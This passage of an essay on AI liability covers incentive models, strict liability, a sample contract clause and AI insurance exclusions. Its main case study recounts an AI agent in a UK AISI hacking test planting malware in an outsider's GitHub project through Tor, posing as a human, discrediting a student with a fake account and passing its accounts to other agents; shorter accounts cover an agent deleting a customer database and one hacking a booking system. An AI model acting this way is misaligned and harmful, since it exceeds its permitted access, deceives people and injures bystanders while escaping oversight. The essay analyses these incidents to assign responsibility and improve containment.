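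All of this is theory, with no data from real firms. Tsoy assumes that the agencies are identical and that the AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out of business. The model covers only ordinary errors that more data can reduce, not catastrophes.

### How a weak rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, although a very strict one may make the product unprofitable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reports a more worrying result. In its model, one developer and one deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then makes the technology safe up to some level, and the deployer can make it safer.

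In their simplest example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. A regulator then requires the deployer to reach 0.49, which the product already exceeds. Because the developer knows the deployer must reach 0.49 in any case, it can cut its own safety work and leave the deployer to fill the gap. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than before the requirement.

That is a fall of only 2%, but the firms' shares of the safety work can change far more. If they split the revenue equally, the developer goes from doing half of the work to doing none, and the deployer's profit falls by about 97%, leaving it barely willing to stay in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple model some weak standard for the deployer backfires under any division of revenue that gives both firms a share. The damage is greater when the developer gets most of the revenue.

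Standards for both firms work much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles. With equal revenue shares, each firm's profit also rises by a third. Each firm gains from the other's extra work, but without the standards neither can trust the other to do it.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on revenue shares before the developer does its safety work, so the developer keeps its share even if it does less. In Tsoy's model, the agencies negotiate after the developer has invested, and they pay less for a worse AI model. Real deployers are somewhere in between. They can test an AI model before they sign, but once they have built a product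 around it, they can't easily leave if the next version is less safe.

Both papers discuss safety standards more than liability, but a court that makes deployers pay for carelessness also sets a standard for them. It would be risky to do this while leaving the developer with nothing to pay. The conditional rule in the worked example avoids this problem because the developer pays if the deployer has met its standard.

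Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, divide liability according to where a problem with the system's data comes from. For a camera that reads number plates at a car park, they would make the developer responsible for an update if the country changes its plate design, but the car park's operator would bear the loss if somebody gets in with a fake plate. For systems that keep learning from use, such as chatbots, they would make the developer and deployer jointly liable when people manipulate the system. They would also stop developers from using contracts to shift the duty to correct unlawful outputs onto deployers or users.

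This fits the finding that both firms need a duty. But jointly liable firms still have to divide the bill afterwards. If they split it in half, the result is the same as under the equal split in the worked example, with only one precaution, so each firm's share needs to depend on what it did.

### Paying firms to look for unknown dangers

Liability for unforeseeable failures can't make a firm take specific precautions against a danger it has never thought of, but it can affect whether the firm looks for such dangers. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability gives uninsured firms the right incentive to learn about risks.

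Suppose a $10,000 study has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in a model. The flaw would cost $20,000 to fix but cause $200,000 of harm if nobody found it. On average the study saves $18,000, which is more than it costs, so the developer should run it.

A developer that has to pay for all the harm gets the whole $18,000 benefit of the $10,000 study, so it runs the study. If it has to pay for only half, its benefit is $8,000, which is less than the study costs, so it doesn't. If the law excuses developers for anything they didn't know, the developer would pay nothing if it skipped the study. Running it would cost $10,000 and carry a 10% chance of having to spend another $20,000 on a fix.

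A negligence rule can also encourage a developer to run the study if courts ask whether a careful developer would have run it. But the court would have to judge how promising the study looked before the accident, and hindsight makes that hard, as it did in the Gibraltar case. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which probably knows more about its model than a court does and has its own money at stake.

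But strict liability can distort testing in other ways. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studies harm that nobody can know about until some consumers have suffered it. A seller that expects to compensate those consumers may secretly test too much, so that it can drop or try to fix a harmful product and make the public less likely to detect the problem. Or it may test too little, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. Lee finds that either immunity for unknowable harm or punitive damages carefully adjusted to the circumstances would remove these distortions.

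Immunity would leave the first victims without compensation and give every developer a reason to argue that its failure was unknowable. Few AI failures are unknowable, and the PocketOS deletion was not one of them. If immunity exists at all, it should be narrow, and developers should have to prove that they qualify for it.

Teitelbaum makes a different argument for negligence, in a paper on dangers that people are unaware of. When a court rules that a careful firm would have taken a certain precaution, it also tells every other firm about the danger. A strictly liable developer might pay its victim quietly, and its competitors would learn nothing. But requiring firms to report incidents would also spread the information, without making victims prove carelessness.

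### The case for strict developer liability

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person was an outsider who had simply booked early, but under negligence law they would have to prove that a firm was careless.

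Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks outsiders should not have to prove this. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already makes people pay for the harm these activities cause, even if they were careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) makes a similar argument based on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, saying that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

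The comparison with tigers fits the development of frontier models better than the ordinary use of AI, because the rule for abnormally dangerous activities applies to uncommon ones. Very few companies train frontier models, but people use AI every day for tasks such as correcting their spelling.

The economic argument for strict liability is that it gives a developer a reason to make good safety decisions even when courts can't observe them. It also affects how widely the developer sells its model. In the worked example, $10,000 of expected harm remains after both precautions. Suppose the sale would earn the two firms $8,000 after they have paid for those precautions. The sale does more harm than good, but firms liable only for carelessness would go ahead with it. A developer that has to pay for the remaining harm would refuse the sale or charge more.

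According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil is mainly concerned with harm to third parties and less with changing how AI companies serve their own customers. That priority seems right because third parties, such as someone bumped from a fitness class, never agreed to the risk.

### Disasters too large for anyone to pay for

Ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters. If a model caused $10 trillion of harm, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and in an extreme case there might be nobody left to sue. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he proposes changing the law so that people could sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, would then make the developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

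Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of that $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $10 million, but the developer could ignore nearly all of it because it could never pay the full damages. The same weakness in the model creates a 1% chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer faces an extra expected cost of 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which gives it a reason to take the larger risk into account.

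This proposal requires somebody to estimate the one-in-a-million chance. If the true chance is one in ten million, the award should have been $100 million, and the court has overcharged the developer by $900 million. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour and rarely allow them to exceed nine times the ordinary damages. The proposal would also work only for disasters that give some warning, and a developer that expected such an award would have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

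### Would it end open models?

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could limit open-source AI. A developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer may earn nothing from these copies, can't see how people use them and can't withdraw them. If it had to pay for all the harm the copies caused, it might stop publishing models.

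Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that special treatment for open models relies on a discredited theory under which charities didn't have to pay for the harm they caused. Someone who gives something away still has to take care. This is a good argument against a complete exemption, but it supports a duty of due care and doesn't establish that open developers should be strictly liable.

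Another answer is to make the deployer pay. Kretschmer and colleagues would put liability first on the deployer that adapts an open model for a specific purpose. An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues that companies couldn't escape liability by using open models, because whoever deploys the model would remain liable.

This gives the deployer a reason to choose its model carefully, but if publishing the weights ended a developer's liability, a developer with a dangerous model would have a reason to publish it. It would be better to keep the developer liable for dangers that were already in the model when it published the weights, and make the deployer liable for those it added. They would sometimes disagree about who introduced a danger, but they could test the original model to find out.

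### Would developers take over their customers' businesses?

Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI developers into deployers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a deployer's mistakes will want more control over the deployer's product, and the surest way to get it is to build the product in-house.

This wouldn't necessarily be bad for safety. In the worked example, a single firm that made both the model and the product would take both precautions without a specially designed rule. But there would be less competition, and in Tsoy's model competition between deployers makes them spend more on safety. Customers might also face higher prices and have fewer products to choose from.

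The conditional rule weakens the motive for a takeover, because the developer doesn't have to pay when a deployer skipped its precautions. A developer could also charge more to deployers with poor safety records, or refuse to sell to them. Either option is much cheaper than entering the travel business.

### Would it hurt small developers and innovation?

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds that the federal moratorium on state rules that Frazier supports would leave a regulatory vacuum. Kretschmer and colleagues, who favour liability, also worry that too heavy a burden on developers would help large firms, which can bear legal risks more easily.

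Part of this objection is weak, because a small developer's accident does as much harm as a large one's. The stronger part concerns benefits that the developer isn't paid for. Suppose a model creates $100 of benefits and $20 of harm, but its developer earns only $10 after other costs. Strict liability would make the developer withdraw the model, even though it does far more good than harm. Often the developer could raise its price instead, since customers receive much of the benefit. Where it can't, the government could subsidise the model without removing the incentive to make it safer, but governments aren't very good at measuring such benefits.

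*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that strict liability for unforeseeable harm is too punitive and would discourage innovation. For cases where a lawsuit would be uncertain or hopeless, it suggests compensating victims from a scheme that the AI industry would at least partly fund.

A shared compensation fund would help victims, but it would weaken incentives if it covered failures that firms could have prevented. If 100 firms contributed equally, each would bear only 1% of the harm it caused and would turn down any precaution that prevented less than $100 of harm per dollar spent. The fund is much easier to defend for failures that nobody could have found, because there was no precaution to discourage.

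### What if the firm can't pay?

A firm can't lose more than it has. In the worked example, a developer with $500,000 would treat any larger harm as if it were $500,000, since either would bankrupt it. With the deployer's approval step in place, the training would save this developer only $5,000, so it wouldn't spend the $6,000 the training costs. A rich developer would also skip the training if half of its victims never sued. Bankruptcy is a practical concern. Character.AI, whose maker was the defendant in the Garcia case, filed for it in October 2026.

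Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that liability alone doesn't reduce risk enough, for both of these reasons. Regulation alone also falls short, because regulators don't know enough about the risks. Using both is generally better than using either alone. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also supports making AI companies pay for the damage they cause, but criticises people who treat this as an argument against regulation.

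Regulation and liability can complement each other. A regulator can require a few precautions that are easy to describe and check, such as an approval step before an agent deletes data, and these requirements bind even a firm with no money to lose. Liability can encourage precautions the regulator doesn't know about, but only in firms that could pay damages.

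## What would a site-conditions clause for AI say?

Firms can divide the cost of surprises in their own contracts, without waiting for a court or a regulator. The developer takes the place of the building owner, because it supplies the model as the owner supplies the site, and the deployer takes the place of the contractor. An owner can make up for bad ground by paying the contractor more. But the deployer pays the developer, so the developer would have to give some of that money back.

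The illustrative clause below combines parts of the building contracts and is not taken from any AI contract. It would go into every contract in the chain. The "seller" is the developer in its contract with the deployer, and the deployer in its contract with the customer.

1. The seller attaches a baseline document to the contract. For each harmful behaviour it has observed, it states the conditions, the frequency in a named test, the worst result and any precaution the buyer should take.
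2. The clause covers harmful behaviour that differs materially from the baseline in kind, frequency or severity (Type I). It also covers unknown behaviour that the baseline does not address and that is abnormal for AI systems doing such work (Type II).
3. Before live use, the buyer tests the system on its own work. It gives the system only the access the job requires, and takes the precautions in the baseline.
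4. A buyer that finds a covered failure tells the seller in writing within three days. Both sides keep their logs, and the seller keeps a working copy of the model version involved. Late notice reduces the payment only by the harm the delay caused.
5. The two sides investigate together, and the seller reports within 30 days. Until then the buyer may stop using the system without paying for it.
6. The seller pays for the buyer's loss from a covered failure, including anything the buyer owes to outsiders, up to an agreed cap. The buyer bears any part of the loss that a precaution it skipped would ordinarily prevent. No cap applies if the seller knew of the failure and left it out of the baseline.
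7. If the two sides disagree, a standing board of three experts decides within 84 days. Both sides comply at once, even if one of them later goes to arbitration.
8. Nothing in the clause reduces what an outsider can recover.

### A baseline that people can count

Frequency is the easiest part of a baseline to measure, but it helps a small customer very little. Suppose the baseline for a coding agent is that it exceeds its instructions in 1% of sessions. A customer that sees one such incident in 50 sessions cannot tell whether the agent is worse than its baseline, because an agent that matches the baseline would produce at least one about 40% of the time. A deployer with records of 5,000 sessions could detect a doubling of the rate, since it should expect about 50 incidents and would almost never see 100 by chance.

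Claims about frequency will mostly come from deployers. A single customer will usually have to argue that the behaviour was different in kind from what the baseline described, or did far more damage. This is why the clause includes severity. Without it, a seller could answer a claim over any disaster by pointing out that 1% of sessions go wrong.

The baseline also has to be part of the contract. The National Academies describe a 1995 case, Millgard, in which a federal appeals court rejected a contractor's claim partly because the owner had kept its soil report out of the contract documents. AI contracts also need a line stating that this clause overrides any "as is" wording elsewhere, so that a buyer doesn't have to win an appeal to establish that. In a Colorado case, a subcontractor had promised that it was familiar with surface and subsurface conditions, and the main contractor argued that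 this promise cancelled the differing site conditions clause. The appeals court disagreed because that reading would have made the clause meaningless.

Virginia's transport department gives a design-build contractor a fixed "scope validation period" after signing to report errors in the state's documents that the contractor could not reasonably have found earlier. After that, the contractor bears the risk of any errors it missed. A similar period could let an AI customer test the system on the customer's own work, and the customer should get a new period whenever the seller changes the model.

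Shifting the whole risk to the buyer when the trial period ends would be a mistake. A short trial is good for catching obvious mismatches, such as an agent that ignores the deployer's approval step, but it will miss most rare failures.

Type II covers failures that nobody thought to put in the baseline. American courts have allowed Type II claims for ordinary materials that behaved strangely, such as clay that became unusually likely to slide when wet. Similarly, a coding agent that emails strangers under a false name is using an ordinary ability in an abnormal way. Where possible, the board should decide what is normal by running other models through the same test.

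### Notice, logs and who pays

Courts in construction cases can be harsh about late or improper notice. An excavation company on Boston's Big Dig lost an otherwise valid claim because it reported contaminated clay four years after finding it. A contractor on a Virginia bypass lost a substantial part of a nearly $22 million verdict, largely because it had not given proper written notice.

Losing the whole claim for failing to give prompt notice would be too severe for a customer with no legal department. A Mississippi court excused a contractor who gave no notice because the state already knew about the soil, and AI sellers will often have a record of the failure on their own servers. The illustrative clause therefore deducts only the cost of the delay. A customer that lets a faulty agent run for another month should bear that month's damage but keep its claim for the first day's.

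The logs matter more than they do in construction, where builders can't repeat an excavation under the original conditions. A developer that has the logs and the original model can rerun the model from just before a failure, change one thing, and see how often the failure recurs.

The payment rule mostly follows the conditional rule in the worked example on care, under which the deployer pays if it skipped its precaution and the developer pays otherwise. Suppose the customer in the earlier example, who paid a deployer $60,000 a year, lost $500,000 when the agent did something that neither baseline described. Suppose also that the deployer had told customers in its baseline to keep a separate backup, which would have saved $200,000, and this customer had none. The customer bears $200,000. The deployer pays the other $300,000 and recovers it from the developer, provided that the deployer took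 its own precautions and both caps are high enough. Under the standard terms, the customer would have borne at least $440,000.

The liability caps have to be based on the possible harm rather than a year's fees, though a seller would also want an annual limit on its total liability to all its buyers in case one flaw affects them all at once.

The clause is less generous to buyers than the conditional rule in one respect. A buyer that took every precaution still bears the loss from a disclosed failure if the failure happens about as often and does about as much damage as the baseline stated. The buyer knew those estimates before agreeing to the price, just as a contractor prices the first ten boulders. Making buyers bear these losses weakens the developer's reason to fix disclosed failures, unless buyers pay more for a model with fewer of them.

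### A board that is ready before the dispute

Under FIDIC's 2017 Red Book, the parties appoint a dispute board of one or three members at the start of the job. The board normally has 84 days to decide a dispute, and both sides must comply with its decision immediately. A side that disagrees has 28 days to object and can then go to arbitration. If neither side objects in time, the decision is final.

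The main attraction is speed. Metcalf waited more than ten years for a ruling about its soil, and an AI buyer can't wait that long because the seller may have retired the model by then.

Paying for the board is harder. Even at 0.3% of the contract price, the top of the range for American tunnel boards, a $600,000 model contract would contribute only $1,800 a year, which might buy a few hours of an expert's time. Sharing a board among many firms would solve this. If 500 contracts of that size contributed at the same rate, the board would have $900,000 a year, enough for a small permanent panel that could settle minor claims from documents alone.

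Deployers and developers should fund the panel equally, so that it doesn't depend on a few large developers. The panel should also publish its decisions, with the firms' names removed if necessary. Otherwise every buyer would have to learn separately what counts as abnormal behaviour.

### What the clause would have done for PocketOS

PocketOS would have claimed against Cursor, the firm it had a contract with. With Cursor's documentation as the baseline, Cursor would pay if the approval step for terminal commands was on, and PocketOS would bear the loss if it had switched the step off. Which of these happened is unknown, but Cursor's logs should show it, and the notice and investigation rules could have brought it to light within days.

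If Cursor had to pay, it might argue that it should pay less because PocketOS had no recent backup stored elsewhere. Whether that argument worked would depend on whether the baseline told customers to keep one. A deployer that wants to rely on its customers' backups has to ask customers to keep them, which is useful in itself.

Cursor's own claim against Anthropic would be weaker. The system card for Opus 4.6 had already described the model taking credentials, so that part was foreseeable. It is less clear whether the deletion was foreseeable, because the card reported more caution than before. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for a later model, supports this with failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6 on a test of destructive behaviour in production systems.

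A buyer who saw a failure rate of 8.2% in the baseline could hardly call a destructive command unexpected, even though the rate had fallen from one in four to one in twelve. A buyer who read only that the model had become more careful would have a better case for calling it unexpected. A board could reasonably decide against Anthropic if the baseline was vague and in its favour if the baseline gave the figure, so a developer has a reason to publish it.

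The clause would not cover Railway, whose delete command lacked the usual delay, because Railway wasn't selling an AI system. PocketOS would need a separate promise from Railway, its cloud provider.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven AI models could hack. The models made 122 attempts to break into practice networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the models open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters developers use to block hacking. Both choices were common in such tests.

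Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with such actions among Mythos 5's 43.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the route AISI had intended the agent to take. Mythos 5 first tried methods within the rules, which failed. It then noticed a machine on the practice network contacting GitHub, and decided to put malware into a GitHub project owned by developers who had nothing to do with the test, so that the machine might download it.

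The agent opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It submitted the malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned its maintainer about the malware. The agent then used a second fake account to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code, and the agent was still arguing when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

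AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor. It had no monitor watching the test itself. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but one agent had left public messages on GitHub telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents had found and used them.

AISI and Anthropic investigated together and published separate reports on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted copies. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. This process is close to what the illustrative clause requires. It shows that two organisations with a lot to lose can share sensitive records.

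Both teams replayed the run with simulated tools. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from an early point. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was well under way, the model gave up on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

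*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results. The researchers replayed the run from just before the agent submitted its code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays, though it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether this would harm somebody. It also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have.

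### Who would have paid for it?

AISI built the test around the model and ran it, so it was both deployer and customer. Its contract would have been with Anthropic, and the closest thing to a baseline was the Mythos 5 system card.

A board would probably find that the behaviour differed in kind from what Anthropic's earlier system cards had described. Anthropic could argue that it was no surprise because, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), those cards had already described both underlying problems: biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. But Anthropic also said it had never seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any previous incident or internal test, so no earlier card could have reported it.

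The difference in frequency may also have been material. The card described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". When Järviniemi and colleagues later ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before finishing. The card also covered a far wider range of behaviour than these scenarios did. GPT-6 Astra reached 32% and no other model exceeded 8%, so Mythos 5 was also unusual among systems of its kind.

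The failure therefore looks covered. How much Anthropic would owe depends on which precautions AISI had skipped.

| Precaution | Who could have taken it | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Block or restrict internet access | AISI | Almost certainly, because the attack took place on the live internet |
| Leave the hacking filters on | AISI and Anthropic | Yes, according to Anthropic, whose filters for Fable 5 would have flagged the attack immediately |
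| Tell the agent not to attack outsiders | AISI | Usually. An explicit ban cut attacks from 25 in 25 of AISI's replays to 3 in 25 |
| Check that the task was solvable by permitted means | AISI | Unclear, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions |
| Monitor the run as it happened | AISI | Probably, if the monitor judged the agent by what it did and not by its stated reasons |
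| Train the model differently | Anthropic | Possibly. Newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, but may have recognised the test |

On these facts, AISI would probably bear most of any loss. Restricting the network would have prevented the attack, whatever led the model to attempt it, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI (2026) has since accepted that test environments must stop models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

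AISI would have a decent reply, because Anthropic did not ask outside testers to seal their sandboxes, state the limits of each task, check that it was solvable and monitor it live until after the incident. If none of this was in the July baseline, AISI had broken only the general duty to limit access to what the job required, and it could argue that a realistic hacking test required the internet. Anthropic would pay if the board agreed, but AISI would pay if the baseline had included the August list of requests. The result depends heavily on what the two sides had written down, but they can settle that before the next test.

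Anthropic's training may also have contributed. In the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. It suspects the remaining flaws contributed to similar incidents. AISI has a related suspicion about Mythos 5 but lacks the training records to test it. A board with confidential access to those records could test it, and might conclude that Anthropic had known about the tendency and left it out of the baseline.

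There is a good case for treating safety tests differently from ordinary purchases. A tester's job is to find failures that the baseline omits, and its findings help the developer and every later buyer. If testers had to pay for each new failure they discovered, fewer would test. A fairer contract would make the tester pay for failures of basic containment and the developer pay for anything that got past a properly sealed environment.

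### Could developers write their way out of it?

A developer might write a baseline so vague that nothing could depart from it. "The agent may take unexpected actions" would cover everything that happened to PocketOS and AISI. The board should ignore any entry that lacks conditions and a frequency. The buyer could then still bring a Type II claim, and the board would compare the model with its competitors. If an entry has two reasonable meanings, the board should choose the one that favours the buyer, just as NEC4 favours the contractor when an owner's site information is inconsistent.

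The opposite trick is to list thousands of failures at exaggerated rates. But buyers can read the list, so a developer that admits to a 5% rate of unauthorised actions will struggle against a rival that admits to 1%. An honest warning that makes a buyer more careful is a benefit. The trick would work better if the few leading developers all exaggerated together. In that case, the parties could use figures from an independent tester such as Gray Swan, although tests can't measure everything that matters.

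If the baseline contains 400 precautions, no small company will follow them all, and the developer could always find one that the buyer had missed. The board should therefore count only precautions that a company of the buyer's size could reasonably carry out.

### What if nobody can find the cause?

After 87 days and many replays, AISI could not confidently explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. A clause that required an explanation would therefore fail in the cases it was meant to cover.

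The illustrative clause mostly avoids this problem, because the board only has to decide whether the behaviour departed from the baseline and whether the buyer took its precautions. It can usually answer both questions from logs and settings. It doesn't have to establish why the behaviour occurred, just as a contractor who hits a boulder doesn't have to explain how it got there.

The developer and the deployer may still disagree about whether the model or the deployer's software was at fault. They could replay the failure with the model alone, then with the deployer's software around it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models sometimes recognise a simulation, so replays are imperfect evidence. If the board still can't decide, a firm that failed to keep its logs should pay. If both firms kept their logs, they would need to divide the cost by a fallback split agreed in advance. An equal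 split gives weaker incentives than the conditional rule, but it would apply only to disputes logs and replays couldn't settle.

Searching the records can take a huge amount of work. When Anthropic looked for cases similar to its other cybersecurity incidents, its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which it then had Claude review. No customer could do this, so the seller should carry out and pay for the search.

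### Would small customers ever get this clause?

A company that pays $200 a month for a coding agent has no power to negotiate. Small building contractors don't negotiate the federal clause either, but they get it because the US government routinely includes it in its construction contracts.

Governments buy a lot of AI, so one could insist on a similar clause, which would give developers experience in pricing it. A trade association could write a short version for small firms, with a fixed baseline, a low filing fee and disputes decided on documents alone. Sellers might still refuse to offer this version to customers who can't threaten to leave. Then only a law could give small customers this protection, as a law already does for most highway contractors on federally funded jobs.

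Deployers could help small customers without a law. A deployer with 5,000 small customers has more bargaining power than any one of them, and enough data to prove a claim about how often a failure occurs. But it would have to pass the protection on to its customers.

### People who never signed

Neither the maintainer of myNetwork nor Demir had a contract with AISI or Anthropic. The illustrative clause does not change any legal claims they had.

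This does little for an outsider who has no valid claim, and the people in the AISI case mostly lost time. But a 1999 English law lets outsiders enforce a promise that a contract makes for their benefit, and American courts have a similar rule. A developer and a deployer could promise in their contract to pay a fixed sum, perhaps $1,000, to anyone who has to deal with an attack by their agent, without proof of negligence. That would pay for a maintainer's lost afternoon, though an outsider with a much larger loss would still have to rely on the courts.

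## Can insurance cover failures that no party can price?

The illustrative clause could leave a developer or a deployer with a large, unexpected bill, and firms usually insure against such bills. An insurer needs a reasonable idea of how often failures happen and what they cost, but it doesn't need to know which database an agent will delete next. Fire insurers likewise price house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

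Insurance could probably cover many ordinary AI accidents. A flaw that affects every customer of a popular model in the same week would be much harder to insure. American insurers have started to exclude AI from their standard policies.

### What an insurer needs

Insurers can cover losses only if they can estimate them and the losses don't all happen at once. The policyholder also must not be able to cause losses at little expense to itself, or it will stop taking care once somebody else is paying. Insurers partly deal with this by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. A company that has to pay the first $50,000 itself still has a reason to keep its AI agent's approval step switched on.

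Estimating losses doesn't always require a long history of claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe how nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A later study found that this was roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had said one in 20,000. The insurers had very little data, but they employed engineers who inspected the plants. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit from a larger market for AI insurance.)

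AI changes faster than reactors do. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then it describes an old model. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test the current system and charge by how much a company uses it. Their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, but an insurer whose customers followed this pattern would have faced about four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023. If it had charged a flat annual premium, it would have lost a lot of money even though the technology was getting safer. The index mixes very different kinds of incident, and Trout and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

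### Why a shared flaw costs so much to insure

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. An insurer covers them all and keeps enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard European regulators set. Investors supply whatever the premiums don't, and want a 10% annual return for putting their money at risk.

| | Failures are independent | One flaw hits everybody |
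|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer must have available | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per company, before running costs | About $10,800 | About $100,000 |

When failures are independent, each company pays a premium slightly above its average loss of $10,000. When the companies share a flaw, each premium rises to ten times the average loss, because the insurer has to pay investors every year to keep $900 million available for a once-a-century disaster. Most companies would rather go uninsured than pay that much.

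The true price would be lower than $100,000, because a large insurer can use the same money to back other risks. A model flaw and a Florida hurricane are unlikely to cause disasters in the same year. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, specialize in combining such risks. But combining risks works only while each disaster is small compared with the money available, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover almost nothing above $50 billion.

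It is uncertain how much AI risk is common to many customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through an API, but most flaws will harm only some of the customers exposed to them. The PocketOS deletion required an agent that would use a stray credential, a token with full permissions, and backups stored beside the data. Other customers used the same model without losing their databases. An insurer that requires separate backups therefore reduces both the size of each claim and the chance that one flaw leads to a thousand claims.

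### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

For years, most business insurance didn't mention AI, so a policy that covered injuries or professional mistakes probably covered them when AI was involved. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers are changing this because one AI failure can lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated AI inspector on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

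In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures somebody or damages their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes all three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for injury and damage from a firm's products and finished work. The narrowest, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to personal and advertising injury.

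The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That plainly includes a coding agent. The reach of "arising out of" is less clear. If an engineer asks a chatbot to check the drawings for a ladder and the ladder later collapses, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. As of July, no leading case had settled how courts would read the phrase.

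Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance had filed their own exclusions, and that American regulators had approved more than 80% of such filings. But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use the wording. Berkley's exclusion is for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, and it is broad enough to exclude a company's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

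In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still said nothing about AI. In November, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and warned that most clients hadn't checked. Both reports can be true because insurers normally add exclusions when policies come up for renewal.

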